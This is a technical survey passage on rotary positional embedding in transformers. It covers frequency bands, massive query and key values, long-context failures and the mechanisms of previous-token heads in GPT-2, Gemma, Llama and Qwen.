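| Fastest three quarters | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of frequencies unrotated gave the lowest perplexity on both datasets. This did no harm, but it improved on full rotation by only 0.02 on Wikipedia and less than 0.001 on FlanV2, differences small enough to be random variation between training runs. On Wikipedia, the model without rotation in its fastest quarter also did slightly better than the fully rotary one, which does not follow from the argument.

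The test also used contexts of 8,192 tokens, where the slowest pairs turn very little. The benefit is expected at much greater lengths, which Barbero and colleagues lacked the resources to test. *LeRoPE* (2026) instead adjusts the frequencies during training, which adds one learned number per pair, or 32 in each of its models.

### Very large values in queries and keys

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) looked at single coordinates instead of pairs. They measured the size of each query and key coordinate over a whole text and called that size massive if it was more than five times the average for the head. Massive values appeared in query and key vectors but not in value vectors. They were in similar coordinates across heads, in the slow part of the rotary range. GPT-2 and OPT, which do not use rotary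 embedding, had no such concentration.

To find out what these values do, they replaced them with an average value while the model read the prompt, and left the generation of the answer alone. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent:

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Finding a short passkey in filler text | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
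| Film review sentiment | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Facts about cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about sports | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
| Facts about art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

When the massive values were replaced, performance collapsed on tasks that depend on information in the prompt, while recall of facts learned in training declined much less. Replacing other values changed no score by more than three points. Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values are essential for understanding the context and matter less for stored knowledge.

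The contrast is real but smaller than it looks from the scores. Guessing whether a film review is positive or negative would score about 50 percent, so a score of 1.8 percent suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. On the same reviews, Llama's perplexity rose to about 80 and its output became highly repetitive. The city questions have yes-or-no answers, so Gemma's fall from 99.7 to 76.4 percent removed nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The control was also mild, because replacing small values with an average changes a query much less than replacing its largest ones.

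A small replication compared the original Llama-2-7B with a version that Sakana AI had recalibrated after removing the rotary encoding from the trained model. The modified version had 39 percent fewer massive values in its queries and 11 percent fewer in its keys. Disrupting the largest values reduced the original model's passkey accuracy from 100 percent to zero, but the modified model stayed at 60 percent. Sentiment accuracy fell from 44 to 5 percent in the original and from 30 to 15 percent in the modified version.

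The passkey test had only 20 trials, but it suggests that a model can find information in its context without relying on these values. They still have a function in the modified model, where setting them all to zero raised perplexity from 1.5 to 23. The same change raised the original model's perplexity from 1.3 to about 1,500.

### Removing a pair and removing its rotation

If slow pairs carry content, deleting them should impair retrieval, while stopping their rotation should make little difference. Two studies of trained models each address half of this prediction.

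In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) removed the slowest rotary frequencies from retrieval heads, which copy needed information from earlier in the text. Bayram located these heads by hiding a random five-character passphrase in passages from old books. Setting the slowest 32 of the 128 coordinates to zero in these heads reduced recall of the passphrase from 100 to 18 percent. Recall stayed at 98 percent when 32 random coordinates were zeroed instead, and zeroing the slowest 32 in other heads in the same layers had no effect. The result went in the same direction in all five models tested, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters and come from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

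Bayram also tested whether the size of a coordinate's weights in $W_Q$ predicts how much retrieval depends on it, and found that it did not. By this measure, retrieval heads had larger weights than other heads in OLMo-2 but smaller ones in Qwen2.5. A coordinate's frequency predicted its importance better than the size of its weights did, so ranking coordinates by size alone can miss ones that a head needs.

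Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, left the pairs in place and stopped their rotation. They applied p-RoPE to five trained models without retraining and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text 4,096 tokens long. The table shows the results of not rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs. The last column gives the angle, calculated from each model's base, that the fastest of these pairs would otherwise have rotated across the whole text.

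| Model | Perplexity, all pairs rotating | Slowest quarter fixed | Largest turn removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.52 | 81.66 | 235° |
| Llama-2 | 2.54 | above 100 | 235° |
| Llama-3 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 12° |
| Qwen3 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7° |
| Phi-3 | 2.84 | 46.36 | 7° |

In four of the five models, the angle explains the outcome. For turns of up to half a circle, rotation can change a pair's contribution by at most

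$$2\, r_k \sin(n\theta_k / 2),$$

which is about 0.2 times $r_k$ at 12 degrees. Oka and colleagues infer that Llama-3 and Qwen3 barely use their slowest pairs. However, fixing a pair leaves its content match in place, so the test shows only that the rotation was unimportant at this length. The sharp drop in recall when Bayram deleted such pairs indicates that models do use them. Together, the two results fit the view that slow pairs match content.

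Phi-3 is the exception, since fixing even the slowest tenth of its rotary pairs raised perplexity to 46, although those pairs turn by less than one degree over the text. Oka and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Phi-3's sparse attention, in which some layers skip blocks of tokens. It is hard to see how removing so small a rotation could have such a large effect, so the result is weak evidence of how the model uses slow rotation.

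### Slow pairs that respond to distance

Some of the longest arrows belong to pairs with a positional function. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, averaged all the queries and all the keys in a head, which leaves one wave per pair. A rotary offset feature is a pair whose average contribution is lower at every other distance in the context than at distance zero. For a context of $N$ tokens, this requires

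$$\theta_k < \frac{2\pi}{N}, \qquad \delta_k > \pi + \frac{N\theta_k}{2} .$$

The first condition means the pair never completes a full turn. Under the second, the key's arrow starts in a direction from which rotation first lowers the contribution, and the context ends before the contribution rises back to its starting value.

The effect appears in a head of Phi-1, a small Microsoft model for writing code, which attends mostly to the last few tokens. Pair 12, a slow pair, has the longest arrows in the head and contributes about −35 to the score at distance zero. Over the first 50 tokens, this contribution is almost the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. Further back, the head's faster waves come into phase again at certain distances and would draw attention to the tokens there, but pair 12 is more negative at those distances and keeps the scores low. It therefore helps the head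 attend to recent tokens, whatever their content.

Jonasson tested the two conditions on the keys of Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Only about 30 percent of the pairs in each model are slow enough to meet the first condition, yet they include 92 to 97 percent of the pairs with unusually long arrows. Positional and content explanations both predict long arrows in slow pairs, so this result does not favour either. The angles are more informative. The second condition allows only about a third of all angles, but between 66 and 88 percent of the long-arrow pairs have an allowed one, which content matching alone gives no reason to expect.

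A pair can still do both jobs, because its average arrow determines how it responds to distance, while differences between tokens can carry content. In the pairs with the longest arrows, however, most tokens differ very little. In the Phi-1 head, only two of more than 800 keys gave a positive product with the average query, and both belonged to attention sinks. Similarly, the slow pair in Gemma's apostrophe head had one key for the start token and nearly the same key for every other token. In these two heads, the longest arrows distinguish special tokens from ordinary ones, so finer distinctions between words must depend on smaller differences or other pairs.

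Oka and colleagues also give a positional explanation for where the bands appear. They asked which frequency makes $\cos(m\omega)$ vary most over positions $m$ from 0 to the training length $L$. With $x = \omega L$ for the total angle turned, the variance is

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sin 2x}{4x} - \left(\frac{\sin x}{x}\right)^2 .$$

A very slow pair hardly varies, and a very fast one has a variance of about one half. The maximum is at $x \approx 3.66$, or 0.58 of a full turn over the training length. The band should therefore appear near pair

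$$k^* = \frac{d}{2}\, \log_\theta\!\left(\frac{L}{3.66}\right).$$

| Model | Predicted pair | Measured pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 107 | 116.7 |
| Llama-2 | 49 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3 | 43 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3 | 38 | 43.4 |
| Phi-3 | 36 | 36.7 |

The measured values, averaged over all heads and layers, follow the prediction but lie at slower pairs, which turn by between a tenth and a half of a circle over the training length. That is enough rotation to make the band depend on distance at full length, but not enough for a complete cycle.

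To see how the band moves, Oka and colleagues trained small 16-layer models whose heads have 64 pairs. With a base of 10,000, increasing the training length from 512 to 1,024 and then 2,048 tokens moved the band's average position from pair 30 to 46 and then 52. A larger base moved it towards lower pair numbers, from 30 at base 10,000 to 17 at base 500,000 with a training length of 512 tokens. The band was absent after the first pass through the training data but present by the sixth, and then stayed in place. In larger models, it also remained after later training on longer texts.

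The formula works less well for these small models. With a base of 500,000 and 2,048 training tokens it predicts pair 31, but the measured average is 17. The average includes heads that mostly use fast pairs, so it may not describe any particular band. Where the base equals the training length, the formula gives pairs 51 to 53, while the measured average is about 60. (Oka and colleagues list a prediction of 59 for these cases, which does not follow from their formula.)

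Setting the base equal to the training length also moves the useful range into the slowest pairs. After training on 512 tokens, a model with a base of 512 had a perplexity of 19.6 at that length, slightly worse than the 19.4 of a model with a base of 10,000. At about 2,500 tokens, its perplexity was 24, compared with 84 for the model with the larger base.

### Why rotary attention fails in long texts

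A pair that barely rotates over 4,000 tokens may complete several turns over 100,000, so whether a pair counts as slow depends on the length of the text. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) showed that the extra attention given to similar tokens over random ones declines with distance, and derived a minimum base for each context length. Below this minimum, a model can still have low perplexity but lose the ability to retrieve distant information.

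*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, as the context grows, rotary attention stops favouring nearby positions over much more distant ones. It also stops ranking tokens consistently, so a key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different one. The probability of each failure approaches one half.

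Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, connected these failures to how much of a score comes from fast pairs. Let $D(n)$ be the score of one key minus the score of another when both are $n$ tokens before the query. If $D(0)$ is positive, a semantic reversal happens at every offset where $D(n)$ is negative. $D(n)$ is also a sum of waves, so it has a fast part and a slow part. Over many distances, the fast part behaves like random noise with a mean close to zero and a variance of about $U_H^2/2$, where $U_H^2$ is the sum of the squared wave sizes of the fast pairs.

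Suppose the slow part gives the right key a constant advantage of 3. If $U_H$ is 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 and puts the wrong key ahead at about 2 percent of distances. If $U_H$ is 6, this happens at 24 percent of distances. When the text is long enough for the slow pairs to complete many turns too, the constant advantage disappears and the wrong key is ahead at close to 50 percent of distances.

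Reducing the fast part prevents reversals but causes what Wu and colleagues call positional insensitivity, where the score changes so little from one token to the next that the head cannot tell neighbouring positions apart. They proved that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys will suffer at least one of these failures beyond some context length. Earlier proofs made assumptions about how queries and keys are distributed or how evenly a head uses its frequencies, whereas this analysis works with the unequal wave sizes found in trained models.

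They then examined Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 long-context tasks. Reasoning tasks tended to be more vulnerable to reversals, and tasks that require finding several items were more vulnerable to positional insensitivity. For the reasoning tasks, they weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation in selected heads, and for the tasks with several items, they strengthened the fast pairs. Accuracy improved on 63 percent of the tasks for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and on 65 percent for Llama, by up to 25.

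These gains are probably overestimates. For each task, Wu and colleagues tried several settings on the same examples and reported the best result, so some improvement would appear by chance. The experiment shows that the balance between fast and slow pairs can affect accuracy, but it doesn't measure the gain on new examples.

### Differences between heads, models and training data

The pattern of fast pairs for position and slow pairs for content holds better on average across heads than for any one head. The apostrophe head uses fast pairs to find a particular word at a particular distance, and the Phi-1 head uses a slow pair to keep its attention local. The balance also differs between models. Tasks that ask for the item just before or after a target were among the most vulnerable to semantic reversals relative to positional insensitivity in Qwen3, but ranked between 34th and 38th of 49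 in Llama 3.1.

Training data may explain part of this variation. According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, the frequencies a model learns to use match the distances over which tokens depend on each other in its training texts. In natural language, these dependencies are roughly similar at short and long scales. A model trained on data with a different structure could therefore use its frequencies differently.

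The newest model in these measurements is Qwen3, from 2025, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the designs of late 2026. Many of those designs use rotary embedding only in local layers, or leave the slow pairs unrotated in global ones. In a local layer with a window of 1,024 tokens and a base of 10,000, 28 of 64 pairs would never complete a turn, compared with 18 in Llama-2's full context, so more of the head would behave as if it had no rotation.

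For weight-based analysis, the angle a pair turns through over the relevant distances is a better guide than its label as fast or slow. If the pair turns by 10 degrees, its contribution changes by at most 17 percent of $r_k$, and a single matrix describes it fairly well. If it turns by 90 degrees, the change can reach 1.4 times $r_k$, and the analysis has to include the offset.

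## How heads find the previous token

Models with very different positional schemes contain heads that attend mainly to the previous token. These heads produce nearly the same attention pattern, a bright line one step below the diagonal, but they compute it in different ways, sometimes within a single model.

Induction heads, such as the one that finds "Potter" after a second "Harry", depend on previous-token heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the task takes two layers because "Potter" and the second "Harry" initially share no information. According to *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the previous-token head's value and output matrices also turn the copied "Harry" into a new vector. The residual stream can therefore hold "the previous token was Harry" without confusing it with "this token is Harry".

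### Matching position vectors directly

With absolute position vectors, $W_{QK}$ can rotate each key's position vector onto that of the next position, as in the earlier 30-degree example. A first-layer head in a small two-layer model without feed-forward layers uses position vectors in much this way. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes where this head attends when the model receives only position vectors, only token embeddings, or both. With position vectors alone, a query at position 8 puts nearly all its attention on position 7. With token embeddings alone, averaged over random sequences, it puts all its attention on the start-of-text token. With both, it divides most of its attention between those two places, and positions 6 and 8 get about 7 percent each.

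Another first-layer head in the same model attends two tokens back. Using position vectors alone, it puts 59 percent of its attention on offset 2, 28 percent on offset 1 and 10 percent on offset 3.

Training can also find a solution that involves no rotation. *Sparse attention 4* describes a toy task that a model cannot learn without position vectors. Once it has them, the vector for the previous position moves in the opposite direction from those for the current position and the two before the previous one. Along the direction $s = (1, 1)$, the learned query-key matrix gives

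$$s^T W_{QK}\, s = -1.1 ,$$

so two position vectors on the same side lower the score and two on opposite sides raise it. Only the previous position is on the opposite side from the query. This is enough for a query at one fixed position, but a language model needs a rule that works throughout the text.

### GPT-2 Small after blurring its position vectors

GPT-2's main previous-token heads do not seem to use direct matching, although the helix of the model's position vectors would make it possible. In 69 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, the previous token gets more attention on average than any other offset. Most of these heads are far from precise. The clearest case is L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting both from zero), where the second most attended offset gets only 1 percent as much attention as the previous token, compared with 33 percent in L2H2 and L3H3.

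Experiments from 2023 tested whether these heads rely on exact positions by averaging the position vectors in groups of ten. Ten neighbouring positions then share one vector, so a head that worked by matching these vectors could no longer tell the tokens in a group apart. The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly changed. The model also still repeated "apple orange" in the right order, with over 99 percent probability on "apple" as the first word, and over 99 percent on "orange" when the words were swapped. Performance started to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

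The causal mask also provides information about order. Each position can attend to one more token than the last, so early heads that spread their attention over all available tokens write something slightly different at each position, and later heads can read the difference. A second intervention supports this explanation. It leaves the position vectors intact but stops every fifth token from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3, which visibly disrupts the attention pattern of L4H11. However, it does not show which early heads matter, because it blocks both broad heads and early previous-token heads.

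To find the position information that is present at a given layer, one can run the model on a single word repeated 1,024 times. Every position then has the same token, so any variation in the residual stream comes from position. Subtracting the mean over positions gives what the experiments call extended positional embeddings:

$$e_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{1024} \sum_{j} x_j^{(\ell)} ,$$

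where $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ just before layer $\ell$. The choice of word makes almost no difference. Before layer 0, these vectors are the original position vectors apart from their mean. By layer 2 they form a different helix, though it lies in nearly the same three dimensions, at angles of only 8 to 10 degrees from the first. Anyone who multiplies the original position vectors by the query-key matrix of L2H2 is therefore using the wrong helix.

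### A rising score with a dip at the current token

Before causal masking, attention head L2H2's scores increase with position near the query, so some tokens after the query score higher than the previous token. The mask removes these later tokens. The current token would then score highest, but L2H2 gives a low score to any token that resembles the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

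The query points along the helix rather than at a particular point on it, which makes neighbouring positions easier to separate. Suppose positions lie on a circle, 3 degrees apart. A query that points at the previous position scores it only $1 - \cos 3^\circ = 0.0014$ above the positions on either side. A query that points along the tangent changes the score by $\sin 3^\circ = 0.052$ from one position to the next, 38 times as much. The larger difference is useful because token embeddings and the outputs of other heads also have components along the position directions.

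A simple numerical model reproduces the behaviour. Let the score fall by 1.1 with each step back, and let any token identical to the current one lose 5 points. In a long text, the head attends as follows:

| Offset | All tokens different | Previous token identical to the current one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 63.3% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 21.1% |

The slope of 1.1 makes offset 2 receive a third as much attention as offset 1, as in L2H2. The right-hand column shows the weakness of this method: a repeated word makes the head skip a token. L4H11 does have trouble with repeated tokens. An ALiBi head could combine its distance penalty with the same suppression of the current token, up to the 63 percent ceiling its slopes impose.

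Six heads in layers 1 to 3 have this dip at the current token: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. L4H11 has a peak at the previous token instead. Averaging the extended positional embeddings in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head's pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 has little effect on L4H11. L4H11 probably combines signals that the six earlier heads have left in the residual stream. It could do this by comparing the earlier heads' copy of the previous token with the tokens themselves, which would also explain its difficulty with repetition, but the experiments did not test this.

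Changing what L4H11 attends to can change what the model copies. When GPT-2 is asked to repeat "ninja turtle pirate" and has just written "ninja", it gives "turtle" a probability of 99 percent. If L4H11 is made to attend from "pirate" to "ninja", as though "ninja" came just before "pirate", and its output is doubled, the probability of "pirate" rises to 65 percent and that of "turtle" falls to 26 percent. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, presumably because later heads also use the less precise signals from the earlier layers.

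*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) reports another case in which GPT-2 finds tokens in order without relying mainly on its position vectors. Some of its heads copy the capital letters that form an acronym. Swapping the position vectors of the first and third capitals had little effect on which letter these heads attended to. Changing attention to the start-of-text token affected performance, especially for the first letter.

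### A rotary head built by hand

Rotary models have no position vectors to match, but a single rotary head can find the previous token without help from earlier layers. The construction needs the same query at every position, whatever the token there, and a key that is this query turned ahead by one token's rotation. Let $q$ be the query and $k = R(1)\,q$ the key. Then

$$s(n) = q^T R(-n)\, R(1)\, q = \sum_k |q^{(k)}|^2 \cos\big((n-1)\,\theta_k\big) ,$$

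where $q^{(k)}$ is the query's arrow in pair $k$. Every cosine equals 1 at offset 1, so all the waves peak there together.

Pairs that rotate quickly make the peak sharp. If a pair turns by 1 radian per token and $|q^{(k)}|^2$ is 10, offsets 0 and 2 score 4.6 points below offset 1 and each get 1 percent as much attention. The same gap requires a squared length of 920 at 0.1 radians per token and about 900 million at 0.0001 radians.

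As with sinusoidal vectors, a second, slower pair is needed to separate the true peak from near misses. The table shows the scores when each pair has a squared length of 10:

| Offset | 1 radian per token | 0.32 radians per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| 7 | 9.6 | −3.2 | 6.4 |
| 45 | 10.0 | 2.2 | 12.2 |

Wendler built such a head with 64 coordinates and tested it on 20 tokens. Its key is $(1, 0, 1, 0, \dots)$ for every token, and its query matrix is $W_Q = \alpha R(-1) W_K$, where $\alpha$ controls how sharp the attention is. Wendler tried values of 1, 10 and 100, and thinks the pattern at 100 resembles those of real previous-token heads. With a base of 10,000, the previous token scores $1.08\,\alpha$ above its neighbours, and the fastest four of the 32 pairs account for 90 percent of that gap.

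Getting identical queries from different tokens is difficult because $W_Q$ is a linear map and generally gives different results for the embeddings of "dogs" and "bark". A head can produce a constant query if all residual-stream vectors share a component, meaning that some direction $u$ satisfies $u^T x_i = c$ for every token, with $c$ nonzero. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can then read only that direction. The designer may supply the constant as a bias, or earlier layers may learn to write it.

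### Theorem 5.3 and the heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues turned this construction into a theorem. They say that a head can learn a previous-token pattern if, for any maximum length $N$ and any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, some choice of weights gives

$$a_{i,\,i-1} > 1 - \epsilon$$

at every position up to $N$ that has a previous token. Their Theorem 5.3 states that a rotary head can do this, and can attend to the current token in the same sense. The proof uses constant queries and keys and makes them longer. This widens the gap between the peak and every other offset until the softmax gives almost everything to the peak.

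Barbero and colleagues then looked for the construction in Gemma 7B, whose first layer has both kinds of head. A query and key score highest when they line up perfectly after rotation, and that maximum is the product of their lengths (divided by 16 in Gemma). On ordinary tokens, two heads that attend to the current token had scores between 70 and 91 percent of the maximum. In the previous-token head, the scores for the previous token reached only 18 to 45 percent. The construction therefore describes this head less closely, and Barbero and colleagues point out that the head has the harder task of learning a different rotation for each pair of dimensions.

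The head is still very precise. For the seven ordinary tokens listed, the previous token scored between 14 and 35 and the current token between −1.5 and 5.2. The gap was always more than 10 points, so the previous token received over 20,000 times as much attention as the current one.

### What one head cannot do without positional encoding

Barbero and colleagues' Proposition 5.2 rules out a previous-token head in the first layer of a NoPE model. The proof needs only three tokens, a start token followed by the same word twice. The two copies have the same embedding and so the same key, and the third token gives them equal scores:

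$$a_{3,2} = a_{3,3} < \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

No choice of weights can make a head give the previous token more than half of its attention. By the same argument, no head can always attend to the current token.

But the two copies differ after the first layer. If a first-layer head attends evenly to every available token, the start token contributes half of the head's output at the second position and a third at the third position. Barbero and colleagues limit their claim to a head in isolation, and Kazemnejad and colleagues had already proved that later NoPE layers can express attention by distance.

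*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives an explicit three-layer construction. The first layer recovers each token's absolute position, the second contains a previous-token head, and the third contains an induction head. A mask stops each token from attending to itself, so the previous-token head, unlike L2H2, does not have to suppress the current token. Trained models can also learn the behaviour, as in *Real-Time Research Recording*, where a two-layer toy transformer without position vectors learned to predict the previous token.

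Similarity between neighbouring positions may help NoPE models find the previous token. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) found that these models tend to have more similar vectors at nearby positions, even before training. Averaging over the available tokens explains this. If the tokens' vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the averages at positions $j < i$ (counting from one) have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{j/i}$. For position 100, this is 0.995 with position 99 and 0.71 with position 50. But position 100 is most similar to itself, so a head that used this cue would also have to suppress the current token. The cue also weakens in long texts. At position 1,000, the similarity is 0.9995 with the previous position and 0.9990 with the one before that.

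### Slash patterns in rotary models

Attention that follows a fixed offset appears as a diagonal line when one plots queries against keys. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, call this a slash pattern and define it for any offset $n$. A head is slash-dominant at offset $n$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{N-n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{N} a_{i,\,i-n} \right] \ge \kappa ,$$

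where the expectation is over prompts of length $N$ and $\kappa$ is a threshold. They studied Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 500 long prompts, cut to 6,000 tokens each. For offsets of 0 to 4 they set the threshold at 0.1, and they left out the first four positions, which attract unusual amounts of attention.

Their lists for offset 1 contain 39 heads in Gemma, 50 in Llama and more than 80 in Qwen. Few of these are previous-token heads in the usual sense. In Gemma, L0H7 gives the previous token 90 percent of its attention on average, but the next-highest head gives it only 36 percent. A threshold of 0.1 also admits heads that only favour recent text. For example, an ALiBi head with slope 1/2 and equal content scores for all tokens would qualify at offsets 0, 1 and 2.

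L0H7 is probably the head that Barbero and colleagues examined and numbered as head 8 of layer 1. Cheng and colleagues tested whether such heads depend on meaning by replacing the prompts with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Most of the slash patterns persisted, and many became stronger. L0H7 rose to 99.9 percent, and the second Gemma head, L19H13, went from 36 to 74 percent. The pattern therefore does not depend on meaningful text. The increase in L19H13 also suggests that the content of ordinary text draws much of this head's attention elsewhere, so position alone does not determine where it attends.

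Before rotation, the queries and keys in these heads are nearly the constant vectors that the construction needs. Cheng and colleagues took the matrix of all queries in a text and measured its largest squared singular value as a share of the total. A share of 1 means that all queries lie along a single line. Averaged over the slash heads, this share exceeded 0.9 for the queries or the keys in each model, and it was lower in other heads. The vectors also varied little in length. As a result, the rotary waves have nearly the same sizes and angles for every pair of tokens, and the score depends mostly on the offset.

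A head meets this description if either its queries or its keys are nearly constant. In Qwen's strongest previous-token head, L21H15, the share is 0.96 for queries but 0.71 for keys, so the content of the key can still affect the score.

Wendler had suggested looking for purely positional heads by searching for query and key matrices of rank 1. The search would miss L0H7:

| L0H7 in Gemma 7B | Share of the largest component | Components needed for 95% |
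|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream vectors | 0.34 | 180 |
| Query matrix $W_Q$ | 0.18 | 122 |
| Queries | 0.89 | 2 |
| Key matrix $W_K$ | 0.22 | 135 |
| Keys | 0.94 | 2 |

The products of the weights and inputs are close to rank 1, even though neither the weights nor the inputs are. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the embeddings in the first layer of Gemma and Llama. These embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they all make a similar angle with one axis, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ respond strongly to that shared direction. In Qwen, the researchers attribute the nearly constant vectors to large biases that the model adds to every query and key. Both the shared direction and the biases are sources of the constant that Wendler's construction assumes.

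To find out which frequencies matter, they divided the rotary pairs into fast, medium and slow thirds and stopped the rotation of six pairs in one third at a time. A pair that does not rotate adds the same amount to the score at every offset when queries and keys are constant, so it no longer favours the previous token. The table shows the average attention to the previous token:

| Head | Normal | Six fast pairs fixed | Six medium pairs fixed | Six slow pairs fixed |
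|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Llama L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Gemma L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

In the first four heads, the fast pairs clearly account for most of the effect, as the construction predicts. Medium pairs have a small effect and slow pairs almost none. L19H13 loses the same amount whichever third of the pairs is affected, so this result is not evidence that it relies especially on fast rotation.

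Cheng and colleagues also proved that training can produce the mechanism. Their two-layer rotary model receives input-answer pairs, and all its embeddings contain a shared vector. A fixed key matrix turns this vector into $(1, 0, 1, 0, \dots)$, the same constant key that Wendler chose. If the sum of the rotary cosines is nearly flat except for a spike at zero, gradient descent makes the first layer attend almost entirely to the previous token, and the second layer then learns to match inputs. These conditions are sufficient in this simplified model, where only the two query matrices are trained, one after the other, but the proof does not show that large models learned their heads this way.

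Slash patterns also occur at long distances, though they are much fainter. For offsets between 500 and 5,000, Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.001, about five times what each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 5,000 tokens, and found heads that met it in Llama and Qwen. One Llama head, L0H29, meets it at dozens of scattered offsets from 563 to 3,574, as one would expect where many waves happen to line up again.

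The number of heads that share this work in a rotary model may depend on the task. In small models trained on a synthetic task, *Deconstructing Positional Information* found that removing one first-layer head made accuracy collapse, while removing any other head had almost no effect. The many slash heads in the three large models suggest that pretrained models have more redundancy.

### From a pattern to a mechanism

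A clean line below the diagonal is evidence that a head attends to the previous token on the texts tested. It doesn't show whether the head compares position vectors, suppresses the current token, reads signals from earlier heads or relies on fast rotation. Testing on random tokens, a standard check for positional heads, does little to distinguish these explanations because neighbouring tokens drawn from a large vocabulary are almost never the same. A head like L2H2 would therefore pass as easily as one like L0H7.

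A better test is to repeat one word many times. A rotary head with constant queries and keys should still attend to the previous token. Another kind of head finds the previous token by preferring later tokens and penalizing those identical to the current one. Here the penalty applies equally to every token, so it doesn't change the attention after the softmax, and the head should attend most to the current token. In the numerical model above, the current token would get 67 percent of the attention and the previous one 22 percent.

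How a head finds the previous token also determines which calculation on the weights is correct. For the head in the small two-layer model, multiplying the original position vectors by $W_{QK}$ should show the preference for offset 1. The same calculation for L4H11 would leave out the signals from earlier heads that its precision depends on. For L0H7, the correct calculation combines the shared direction of the embeddings with $W(n)$ at several offsets.

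## Whether content and position can be separated in rotary attention

In a previous-token head such as L0H7 in Gemma 7B, the queries and keys are nearly constant, so the attention score depends almost entirely on the offset between tokens. In most heads, the score also depends on the tokens themselves. If the score were the sum of a term for the two tokens and a term for their offset, researchers could study each term separately, as they can in the first layer of a T5 model. Rotary scores do not generally split this way, and researchers disagree about whether that is useful or a defect.

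### A definition of separability

Let $a$ be the content of the query token and $b$ the content of the key token. A score is separable if

$$s(a, b, n) = f(a, b) + g(n)$$

for all tokens and all offsets. Moving a token further away then changes its score by the same amount whatever the token is. The gap between the scores of two possible keys, such as "dogs" and "only", must also be the same at every offset.

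An additive relative bias meets this definition when the residual-stream vectors contain no positional information. In that case $f$ is $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ and $g$ is $b(n)$. In later layers the vectors can contain positional information, so $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ may also depend on distance.

The head from the "only dogs bark" example fails the test once it has rotary embedding. The table shows how far "dogs" scores above "only" when the query is "bark":

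| Scheme | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any additive bias | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rotary, 1 radian per token | 3 | 0.78 | −2.16 | −3.11 |

This holds beyond the example. A rotary score is a sum of waves in $n$, and the two tokens determine the size and starting angle of each wave. If the score were separable, replacing "dogs" with "only" would change it by a constant. But this change is also a sum of waves with the same frequencies, and waves of different frequencies add up to a constant only if they all have size zero. (For a head with $d$ coordinates, this is true once the text has more than $d$ consecutive offsets.) A head that rotates every coordinate pair is therefore exactly separable only if it ignores content.

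The attention score can still be close to the sum of a content term $f$ and a position term $g$. Slow pairs hardly rotate over short distances, so together they behave like $f$. Fast pairs behave like $g$ if their query and key vectors are the same for every token.

### How content moves the peak

Polar coordinates, which describe an arrow by its length and its angle, show where the two kinds of information mix. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, use them to separate the query's and the key's share in each wave. With $\mu_Q$ and $\phi_Q$ for the length and angle of the query's arrow, and $\mu_K$ and $\phi_K$ for those of the key's, pair $k$ contributes

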